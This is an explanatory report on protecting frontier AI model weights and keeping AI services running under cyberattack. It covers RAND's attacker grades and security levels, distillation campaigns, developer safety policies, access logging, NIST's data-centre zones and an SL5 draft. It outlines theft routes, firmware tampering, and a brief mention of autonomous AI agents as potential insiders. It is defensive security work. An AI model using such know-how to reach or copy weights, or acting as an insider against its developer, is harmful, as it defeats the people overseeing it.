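# Securing frontier model weights and keeping AI systems available under cyberattack

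## What has to be protected, and against whom

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The companies that build these models have to stop intruders from copying them, since anyone who holds a copy can run it without following the builder's rules. Hospitals, emergency services and other organisations that rely on the models for decisions about people's safety have to keep them running through a cyberattack, or shut them down without hurting anyone. Different people usually do these two jobs, and a measure that helps with one can make the other harder.

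### The model and the system around it

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, software runs the model on enormous amounts of text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, many times over. The finished weights determine what the model does. Running the finished model is called inference.

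Training a frontier model costs far more than running it, which is called inference. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent per thousand tokens for inference. (A token is a piece of a word; three words make about four tokens.) These prices are old now, but the gap between them still explains the appeal of theft, because a thief pays for inference and not for training. The thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, which is the arrangement the weights fit into. RAND thought a thief might work out the architecture from the weights.

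The size of the file follows from simple arithmetic. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up

10¹² parameters × 8 bits = 8 × 10¹² bits = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte.

A model with one trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. That fits on a portable drive, but nobody can memorise it or read it out over the phone, and it is hard to move across a network unnoticed. For this reason, *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes weights as unusually defensible.

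A training run can last for months, so developers save the state of the model at intervals. If machines fail, training resumes from the latest saved state, called a checkpoint. A checkpoint often includes the training software's working figures for every parameter, which can make it several times larger than the finished weights. Checkpoints should have the same protection as the finished weights, because one from late in the run is close to the finished model and may date from before the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.

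The weights are one part of the system that people use. Serving software loads them onto chips and passes requests to them. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions. Many systems also use retrieval data, which are documents (a hospital's drug protocols, say) that the software searches and adds to the request. Safety classifiers, usually smaller models, screen requests and answers for dangerous content. A thief who takes only the weights leaves behind the classifiers and any monitoring, but does not need them. An organisation trying to restore a service needs all of these parts, in versions that work together.

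### Copying, tampering and interruption

Security specialists divide what they protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read or copy something. An intruder breaches it by copying model weights from a data centre. Integrity means that nobody has altered the system without authority. If an intruder edits the dosing guidance that a clinical assistant retrieves, the assistant may keep answering fluently but give wrong doses. Availability means that the system works when people need it. It is lost if ransomware locks the servers that run an ambulance dispatcher's tool for prioritising calls.

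Published work on frontier models is mostly about keeping weights confidential. RAND limited its 2024 study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, but acknowledged that integrity, availability and planning for the aftermath of a theft also mattered. A developer could follow all of RAND's advice and still be unable to keep a hospital's AI system running during an attack.

The emphasis on weights is justified because nobody can undo their theft. A bank can cancel a stolen card and an administrator can change a leaked password, because both work only as long as the issuer accepts them. Stolen weights work on any suitable machine without a connection to the developer, and the thief can copy them at will. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023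 and a Mistral model in January 2024. A stolen model loses commercial value as better models appear, but if it can help someone build a weapon, that danger does not fall at the same rate.

An outage ends when someone restores or replaces the service, but the harm it causes may be permanent. If an ambulance arrives late because the dispatcher lost the priority tool, restoring the tool doesn't undo the delay. The length of the outage therefore matters a great deal, as does what staff can do without the system.

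### Stolen ideas and distillation

A rival can gain from a developer's work without taking the weights, for example by stealing research ideas. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's earlier work to cover techniques and design know-how. They argue that stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen idea can improve how the thief builds several generations of models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival who had obtained this method before publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every model it later trained. It would still have needed chips, data and capable engineers.

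Ideas are also far smaller than weights. Experts at the RAND workshop said that a discovery as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Limits on outgoing data would not stop such a leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely on dividing knowledge among staff so that few people hold all of it. They would also protect the weights, partly because weights can reveal some of the ideas that went into them.

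The other way is distillation, which means sending a model many questions, collecting the answers, and training a second model on them. Developers do this legitimately to make small, cheap versions of their own models. A competitor that does it against the developer's terms queries the model as a customer and never has access to the weights.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say the companies spread requests across cloud providers and resellers, share premium subscriptions among teams, and use grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations" to get round geographic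 restrictions. According to Lawfare, Anthropic had already reported 16 million exchanges across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google had described an attack of 100,000 queries.

Some of the dates in the advisory do not fit together. The agencies list US models that they say DeepSeek drew on between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after that period and months after R1 came out. Later versions of the DeepSeek models could explain part of the mismatch. After a White House memo made similar accusations in April 2026, a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described the campaign against distillation as a sign of American unease about Chinese progress. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has since threatened "countermeasures"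 if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

An attacker gains more by stealing a model's weights than by distilling the model. Stolen weights give the attacker the original model, whereas the April memo quoted by Defense One (2026) acknowledges that models distilled in this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". RAND's 2024 list of 38 ways to attack weights still includes distillation, and a developer has to deal with both threats. The defences barely overlap, since locking down the weight server guards against intruders copying files, while guarding against distillation requires monitoring paying customers.

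The agencies' remedies can also affect organisations that have done nothing wrong. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists round-the-clock use without idle periods among the warning signs, and silent rerouting to a less capable model among the responses. A hospital's automated monitoring system also runs round the clock, and if a developer mistook it for a distillation campaign, the hospital would get worse answers without knowing it. Developers who adopt these measures first need a way to verify safety-critical customers.

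### The attackers

The amount of protection needed depends on the attacker. RAND grades attacks by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and pairs each grade with a security level that would probably stop it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions in 2026.

| Grade | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
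| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but significant access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups |
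| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The scale grades operations, and one state can mount operations of several grades. RAND estimated that the most capable states could each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they want most. Developers therefore have to judge how badly a state would want their model. Although a disgruntled researcher may have no money or hacking skill, RAND put insiders in OC3 with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment. The defensive measures only partly overlap.

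These grades rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, who agreed much more about what attackers could do at OC1 to OC3 than at the top two grades. Counting publicly known attacks would not settle what attackers can do, because many of the national security experts interviewed said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The budgets can also mislead, because a state reuses tools it has already paid for, and another operation then costs much less than developing them did. The scale grades attackers by people, weeks and dollars, so a small team could perform at a higher grade than its headcount suggests if AI agents take over part of its work.

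RAND designed the scale for theft, but it also applies to attacks on availability, which often require less capability. An extortionist at OC2 or OC3 can lock a hospital's servers or cut its connection to the model without having to find the weights. States may also want to interrupt AI systems. IAPS lists the sabotage of systems that support military, industrial or critical infrastructure projects as a likely aim of Chinese and Russian operations.

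### Who defends what

In a common arrangement, one company develops the model, a cloud company hosts it, and a third organisation, such as a hospital, deploys it in its work. One company can hold two of these roles, as Google does when it runs its models in its own data centres.

The developer is responsible for the weights and checkpoints, for deciding who can access them, and for the safety classifiers. It must also tell customers when an intruder may have altered the model. The host is responsible for the building, the chips, the networks administrators use to manage the machines, and the barriers between customers. The deploying organisation is responsible for its own accounts and access keys, the documents the system retrieves, the links to its own records, and the plan for working without the AI. It must also judge whether carrying on is safe for the people it serves, because neither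 supplier can see what is happening in a hospital ward or dispatch room.

A hospital that uses the model over the internet never holds the weights, so it cannot back them up. It depends on the developer or a second supplier to restore access to a model. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, has no secret weights to guard, but it takes on the host's work of keeping its copy unaltered and running.

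Some security duties can easily end up belonging to none of these organisations. IAPS puts weaknesses whose defence is "spread across multiple vendors and providers" among the most urgent to fix. It also expects private firms to spend too little on security, because others bear part of the losses from a breach. It notes that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities after a breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone. A deploying organisation may not be told about an intrusion at its supplier, so it should make notification a contractual duty.

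### How long, and how much lost work

An organisation can use two numbers to plan and budget for keeping an AI system running. Suppose a hospital uses one that reads patients' vital signs and warns nurses of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses can score patients by hand during an outage, but other care suffers if they do so for too long. The hospital therefore sets a recovery time objective of four hours, the longest outage it will accept. It also sets a recovery point objective of 15 minutes, meaning that it will accept losing at most the last 15 minutes of alerts and nurses' responses, so it copies those records at least that often. An attack then stops the system at 14:00. If the last usable copy dates from 13:50 and the service is back by 18:00, the hospital has met both objectives.

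A short recovery time requires spending on standby machines, perhaps with a model already loaded, while a short recovery point requires spending on frequent copies of whatever changes. The weights of a deployed model change only when someone updates it, so the hospital's recovery point mostly concerns the records, documents and settings around the model. During a training run, the weights change constantly, and the interval between checkpoints determines how much work the developer loses in a failure.

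Keeping a model available tends to require more copies of its weights and more network connections, which makes the weights harder to protect. A standby server with the weights loaded is one more place they can be stolen from. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the routes to theft, and notes that customers' need for constant online access limits how far a developer can isolate a model. A single copy on a machine with no network connection would be much harder to steal, but a hospital that relies on the model could not reach it. The hospital benefits from a second live site, while the developer would bear the loss if someone copied the weights from that site, as would the public if the model is dangerous.

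## Choosing how strong the protection of weights must be

Strong protection for weights costs money, slows researchers down and can make a service harder to keep running, so a developer has to decide how much protection each model needs. RAND's 2024 study offered a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for making that decision. Journalists and critics of developers now use these levels to discuss weight security.

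### How RAND built the scale

RAND began by listing 38 attack vectors, the separate ways an attacker could get closer to a model's weights, and grouped them into nine categories. Many are familiar to any security team, such as tricking an employee out of a password or attacking software that the owner hasn't updated. Others involve bribing staff, planting a job candidate or, in the most extreme case, taking over the building by military force. RAND included a vector if it found a documented case, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are still secret.

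Experts then scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker, OC1 to OC5, according to the rough likelihood that a single operation of that grade would succeed with that vector. RAND told them to imagine the victim as an average technology company with only basic security, and to count an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. For example, RAND (2024) wrote in its press release that an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, and the most capable state more than 80 per cent.

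RAND used the scores to help decide which measures belong at each security level, from SL1 for OC1 to SL5 for OC5. A defence against a vector first appears at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 for that vector. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a developer can ignore them until it aims for SL4 or SL5. RAND then revised the lists with the experts over several rounds, because measures affect each other and some must back up others that fail.

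| Level | Attacker it should stop | Measures that set it apart from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks (OC1) | Multifactor authentication; commercial security products; a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort (OC2) | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; encryption keys in a dedicated management system; mandatory outside reviews |
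| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; approval by more than one person for sensitive actions; a programme to detect insider threats |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups (OC4) | Isolated weight storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which keeps data unreadable to the host machine during processing |
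| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use; supervised access for everyone; hardware and software only from in-house teams or extremely reliable suppliers |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice, applied everywhere. It doesn't address insiders, which RAND called one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. From SL3 upwards, the developer must assume that an attacker already has some unexpected access, and it needs two independent layers of defence in case one fails. RAND asks for four layers at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL4 the developer also stops relying on ordinary software at the critical points and moves the protection into hardware, which may change how it sets up its data centres. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach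 SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

A developer cannot make up for a gap in one category by spending more on another. Excellent network security does not help if an employee takes a bribe, or if a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a less secure server.

The top level, SL5, also reduces availability. RAND's list of SL5 measures ranks security well above keeping the service running. For example, it bans connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to diagnose a critical fault in production. A hospital that depended on that system would wait longer for the repair.

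### Picking a level for a particular model

RAND's levels describe what each degree of protection takes. They leave open which degree a model needs, and a developer can settle that in four steps:

1. Rate what the weights would let a hostile owner do.
2. Name the most capable attacker likely to make a serious attempt.
3. Pick the level that matches that attacker's grade.
4. List the measures that take longest to put in place, and start those first.

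Suppose a developer expects to finish training a model in 12 months. Tests on the previous version suggest the new one will find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them with little human help. This is a realistic case. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may already rival some of the most sophisticated and best-resourced hacking groups.

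The developer has to rate the model as a thief would use it, without the classifiers and monitoring, and with its trained refusals removed. It should also rate the versions it never plans to release. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that companies keep "helpful-only" research models with no built-in safeguards, and models fine-tuned on dangerous data to see how capable they could become. Some of these may never go through a formal evaluation. Finally, the developer has to consider what the thief could already get for free. RAND left openly published models out of its study because there is no point in guarding one copy of something anyone can download. In this example, no open model is nearly as capable, so the theft would give an attacker something new.

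The developer next considers who would try to steal the model. Criminal gangs could make money with it, so the grade must be at least OC3. Intelligence agencies would want it too, and the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so the model could attract one without being among their top priorities. It is harder for a company to judge whether a state would make the model one of its few OC5 targets, because companies usually cannot see classified intelligence. The developer chooses OC4 and records what would change that decision, such as a government warning or signs that the model can do AI research by itself.

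The developer therefore needs SL4 but is currently at SL3. The slow parts of reaching SL4 are isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing and a security team with experience of state attackers. If the data centre work takes 20 months and the model is finished in 12, the protection will arrive 8 months late. The exposure starts before the model is finished, because a thief could take a late checkpoint during training. The developer can delay the training run, train in whatever part of the data centre is ready, or accept the exposure, in which case somebody senior should sign off on it.

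Timing is the part of this procedure most likely to go wrong. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) argues that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while models improve over months. RAND generally advises finishing one level before paying for the next, but says that a developer that must move up several levels in a few years should start the slow items from the higher levels in parallel.

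### A separate level for ideas

The procedure so far covers only weights. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for the techniques and design know-how behind a model, with 44 attack vectors and five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. A developer can choose different levels for weights and insights. Their example is a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

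A rival who steals several years of algorithmic improvements gets the equivalent of a much larger data centre. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the same hardware becomes about 2.8 times as effective each year (2^(12/8)).

The experts in this study rated human methods of theft, and other routes that don't involve hacking, as highly feasible for all attackers, even amateurs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge among staff, the main principle of their scale, and they divide computer systems in the same way. The divisions start at ISL2 and get stricter with each level. ISL3 adds formal data classification and separate network segments, which a company can probably manage without becoming a different kind of company. ISL4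 and ISL5 include government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

Those upper levels would burden a research company more than the matching levels for weights. A developer can confine weights to a few machines without changing how most staff work, but researchers need to discuss ideas with each other to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say which ideas justify that burden, but they advise any company that may one day need ISL4 or ISL5 to start planning the buildings, vetting and supplier checks now.

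### Turning the levels into something an auditor can check

RAND said in 2024 that its lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A security team can use them as advice, but an auditor needs requirements precise enough to check whether they have been met. IAPS also found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres.

General security standards do not fill this gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026) surveyed the most widely used ones, including ISO 27001, SOC 2 and SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. It concluded that they work well in the settings they were written for, but were not designed for training AI models.

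Some of the gaps come from how a training cluster works. Ordinary security concentrates on traffic entering and leaving a data centre, where a firewall can inspect it, but in a training cluster enormous volumes of data move between chips inside the building, too fast for the usual inspection tools. Operators also run the cluster through a management network, which starts machines and updates their built-in software. An intruder in that network can spread across the whole cluster. Few suppliers make the specialised chips and network cards, so buyers have little power to demand better security.

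The standards also have gaps in what they protect and when operators should act. The Foundation for American Innovation found too little guidance on protecting checkpoints from copying and tampering. Stopping a training run to investigate an alarm wastes expensive computing time, so operators have a reason to hesitate. Outside classified facilities, data centre standards rarely deal adequately with electromagnetic signals leaking from equipment.

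As a stopgap, the foundation recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and documenting where AI hardware needs something different. Developers should treat checkpoint storage and the management network as among their most sensitive systems, and prepare response plans for theft of weights and tampering with training. The study was based on documents and covered only data centres with one owner and one tenant that train frontier models. It does not settle what is needed in data centres that serve live customers, which are the ones hospitals depend on.

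RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) takes a similar approach. It sets out 262 controls, adapted from SP 800-53, to counter 31 attack vectors that the researchers rated as highly feasible. The 2024 list has a similar number, 30, if we exclude the eight vectors that only state-level attackers could use. RAND thinks a developer could phase in the controls within 6 to 12 months.

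The standard gives developers and auditors a common list to work from, which the 2024 study did not. It is still a proposal from a research organisation, and developers are free to ignore it. NIST's agenda for a July 2026 workshop includes the standard and work on SL5 (NIST, 2026). Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have written a first draft for SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. NIST has also begun its own analysis, with a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026) titled *AI Data Center Security Analysis*.

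### What the developers promise

Most leading developers have published a safety policy that says what they will do as their models become more dangerous. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such policies in its 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It is much easier for an outsider to check whether a company has kept some of the security promises than others.

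In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises additional safety and security controls during development for any model that reaches "Critical" capability in an area the company tracks, or that it forecasts will do so. The promise applies whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Controls should start this early because thieves can steal weights before launch. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that details of what OpenAI would add, and when, are vague or missing. A dangerous internal model might also fail to trigger the controls if nobody has evaluated it.

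Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets security goals to reach within about a year, and its risk reports describe what it already does. Its February 2026 risk report lists two measures that resemble ones in RAND's SL4. One allows machines to run only approved programs. The other limits how much data can leave the network, although Anthropic enforces the limit at the network level and SL4 calls for hardware enforcement.

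*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind ties its security levels to the goals of RAND's levels, so a reader can look up which attacker the company means to stop. However, a company can aim at RAND's goal without adopting RAND's measures. The February 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework was more general. For models in its two highest risk classes, Meta said it would restrict access to a small group and protect against hacking and exfiltration.

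*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the policies of twelve developers in December 2025. It found the commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its word. A company that matched the best of its competitors on every point would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. The scores grade written policies on risk management as a whole, so they provide little evidence of how hard it would be to steal any company's weights.

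### What outsiders think the developers achieve

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

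Earlier in the year, *Closing the AI Security Gap* had put the leading developers at roughly SL3. It also described several lapses at Anthropic that had little to do with advanced espionage. In March, the company revealed information about Mythos Preview too early because of a misconfigured publishing system, then accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. In April, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview. Being able to use a model is very different from holding its weights, but SL3 expects suppliers' security to match the developer's.

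According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. After the December story, OpenAI said that it used multiple layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

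| Claim | Where it comes from | Has anyone independent checked it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3 | Assessments described by unnamed sources; Rosen agrees | Partly: Rosen has studied both companies, but Reuters could not verify the report |
| Leading developers are at roughly SL3 | The author of *Closing the AI Security Gap* | No public inspection behind it |
| Anthropic has gaps against states and sophisticated insiders | Anthropic's August risk report | Self-reported, though Rosen's view agrees |
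| Anthropic runs only approved programs and limits outgoing data | Anthropic's February risk report | Self-reported |
| OpenAI has multiple layers of protection | OpenAI's statement | Self-reported |

A company gains little by inventing a weakness, so its admissions of weakness are more believable than its claims of strength. The safest reading is therefore that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could reliably stop an attack by a state in late 2026, and that it is uncertain whether either could stop every attacker in OC3. The December assessments covered only those two companies, so they give no evidence about Google DeepMind or Meta.

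Progress has been slower than RAND thought possible. In 2024, RAND named a set of priority measures, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and cutting the number of people with access, and said developers could introduce them all within a year. Two and a half years later, outsiders still doubt that two of the richest developers have reached SL3. RAND's new estimate of 6 to 12 months for meeting its SL3 standard therefore deserves some caution.

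Anthropic now appears to be slowing its own development to improve security. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli report on the same story, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and imposed strict limits on the use of computers for development. The report found no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

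Better checks are possible. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven security regimes in other US industries and sets out options for AI. Under the strictest, independent government testers would try to break in, and a regulator could suspend a developer's operations. Milder options rely on outside audits or on developers working voluntarily with government testers. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, has backed letting independent evaluators into companies' internal systems to judge how well the companies' safeguards work.

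### How far to trust the scale

The levels rest on expert judgement. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the 38 vectors, and the final scores reflect RAND's sense of where opinion centred rather than a calculated average. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They differed over details at SL3 and over basic questions at SL4 and SL5, including whether only a few dozen people should have access to the weights.

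Counting known attacks can't replace expert judgement, because so many state operations stay secret. RAND thinks the experts are more likely to have underestimated attackers than to have exaggerated them. The lower levels of the scale deserve more trust than the higher ones, because almost any specialist would see a problem at a company that falls short of the SL2 list, while the SL4 list reflects one of several reasonable views.

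It is also easy to read too much into a level. "SL4" does not mean that somebody has measured the chance of theft and found it low. RAND defines SL4 as likely to thwart most standard operations by leading state groups, and each score concerns a single attempt. Several attempts add up. If one operation has a probability *p* of stealing the weights, and *n* operations are independent of each other, the chance that at least one succeeds is

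1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 5 per cent (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The developer's defences would probably stop any given attack, but it would still face a serious risk of having the weights stolen.

The cut-off for including measures has a similar weakness. A security level adds no measures to counter a vector that scores 1 for the attacker it is meant to stop. If a score of 1 covers any chance of success up to 20 per cent, as the example in RAND's press release suggests, some of the vectors left out may still have a real chance of working.

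RAND says the levels are for calibration. They help a developer see whether its security falls well short of what specialists would expect, and they should inform its security team's decisions without replacing them. Somebody has to attack a particular system to get evidence about its security. RAND's SL4 list includes repeated attempts by testers to extract the weights, both by hand and with automated tools. A failed attempt shows only that those testers could not do it, so it is stronger evidence if they have experience of how intelligence agencies work.

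The most serious doubt is whether anyone can defend weights in daily use against a determined state. Some of RAND's experts thought that no system could ever be much of an obstacle to an OC5 operation, while others thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. A model that serves customers has to be connected to some network, and RAND said in 2024 that ordinary products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a capable and determined state.

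Two years later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* gave a partial answer, arguing that builders could already construct highly secure data centres for running models, using proven technologies. They would strip the hardware down to the few functions it needs and use mathematical proof to check the most critical parts. These data centres would have limited connections, fixed software and very little physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An ambulance service might accept those limits, but a company that constantly updates its models for millions of customers probably would not. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototypes, so the idea has not yet been tested against real attackers.

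A defence can also be worth having even if a state could eventually beat it. OC5 operations are rare and expensive, and a developer at SL4 forces a state to use one to steal a model that it might otherwise have stolen with a routine OC4 operation. That may be enough protection for most models. If a developer believes that a state would use an OC5 operation on a particular model, and that the theft would be catastrophic, the developer has to consider delaying the training run or not training the model at all.

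## Restricting who and what can reach the weights

Once a developer has chosen a security level, it has to find out where its weights are. RAND's 2024 study, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, lists cutting the number of copies and the number of people with access among its priorities. Neither needs new technology, but the work is tedious because a company that trains and serves models makes new copies all the time.

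### From a list of copies to a log of reads

The developer starts by listing every copy of the weights, with its location, owner and purpose. Asking each team what it holds will miss some, so the security team should also search the storage systems. It can search by fingerprint, a short number computed from a file's contents, but this finds only exact duplicates. If an engineer compresses a trillion-parameter model from 16 bits per parameter to 4, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, the file shrinks from 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes and its fingerprint changes. The compressed file would still be well worth stealing, so the team also has to look for any very large file that nobody has explained.

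A first list might look like this:

| Copy | Why it exists | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Serving copies in three data centres | They answer customers | Keep, on restricted servers |
| 40 training checkpoints | Engineers needed them in case training failed | Keep the few still in use |
| Compressed copy on a research cluster | An experiment that ended in spring | Delete |
| Fine-tuned version for an outside evaluator | A safety test that ends next month | Keep in the developer's own systems until then |
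| Disk from a failed server | It is waiting to go back to the manufacturer | Destroy |
| Offline backup | Recovery after an attack | Keep, under its own controls |

Removing copies is easier if the developer encrypted each one with its own key from the start. The developer can then destroy a copy's key to make that copy unreadable wherever it is.

The developer moves the remaining copies onto a few systems and decides who can read them. Most staff need to use the model but very few need its weights, so these should be separate permissions. Programs' access should be restricted too, because a monitoring tool with administrator rights on a weight server can read the weights as easily as an administrator can, and the tool often belongs to another company.

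The more people who can read the weights, the more likely an attacker is to compromise at least one of them. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1 per cent chance (an invented figure) each year of bribing, blackmailing or hacking any given employee, and that these chances are independent. If 500 people can read the weights, the chance of succeeding with at least one of them in a year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. If 30 people can, it is about 3 per cent.

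Finally, the developer logs every read of the weights, recording who or what made it, when, how much data it covered and which approval it relied on. The log should be kept on a system that the weight servers' administrators cannot edit. Someone then has to compare the reads with the approved jobs and follow up on any that do not match, preferably the same day.

### The four zones of an AI data centre

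The developer needs a map of the data centre to decide which programs and machines can reach the weights. NIST's July 2026 draft, SP 800-239, provides one, which Guo and Tomlinson adapted from NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers. The draft divides the data centre into four zones. It lists threats to the data centre as a whole, but most of these arise mainly in one of the four zones.

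| Zone | What happens there | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Systems hold training data, checkpoints and weights | Insiders who copy files; poisoned datasets and downloaded models |
| Computing | Accelerators, the specialised chips for AI, load the weights and run them | Customers who break out of their part of a shared machine; data left in chip memory after a job; altered firmware |
| Access | Users and administrators log in; a gateway passes requests to the model; transfer machines move large files in and out | Weak login checks; distillation; malicious prompts; floods of expensive requests |
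| Management | Administrators configure machines, schedule jobs, manage accounts and watch for attacks | Takeover of the controllers that start and update machines |

The weights sit in the storage and computing zones, but administrators in the management zone can change the machines in both. A developer that counts only the people with permission to open the weight files will badly undercount the people who could reach the weights.

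Guo and Tomlinson rank tampering with firmware, the built-in software that starts a machine, among the most serious threats, because the changes can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. They also count contractors and autonomous AI agents as potential insiders. Attackers can also get in through trusted software. In December 2022, one planted a malicious package among the components of PyTorch, a toolkit many developers use to train models. If such a package reaches a weight server, the attacker's code runs with whatever access the server has given the toolkit.

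The draft's remedies are general. Guo and Tomlinson recommend checking every request even if it comes from inside the network, verifying firmware in hardware, using confidential computing, and requiring human approval for critical actions such as deploying a new model. They leave physical, personnel and supply-chain security to separate work, so a developer could not base a complete security programme on this document alone.

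NIST took comments on Guo and Tomlinson's draft until 25 September 2026. Its page for the draft lists only the 27 July version, and no later one seems to have appeared by early December. The draft is voluntary for companies, but *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a Mondaq article by lawyers, expects that a final version could end up in government contracts, as earlier NIST publications did. The article also notes that the draft puts more of the work on data centre operators than on customers or model owners.

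### The strictest design: the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 goes much further. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. Its main use case is a developer whose models do AI research inside the company. The network it describes has no systems open to the public, so a hospital could not use a model stored there.

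The SL5 network is not connected to any outside network, which removes the usual route for a remote intruder. Researchers working on it cannot browse the web or install packages from the internet. Data from outside stays in a separate staging area until the developer has screened it for hidden attacks, but Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a screening method that works reliably against sophisticated attackers.

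The network can join several buildings through encrypted links. Each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. But the link goes down if either device fails and blocks traffic, and the draft leaves open how to provide spares.

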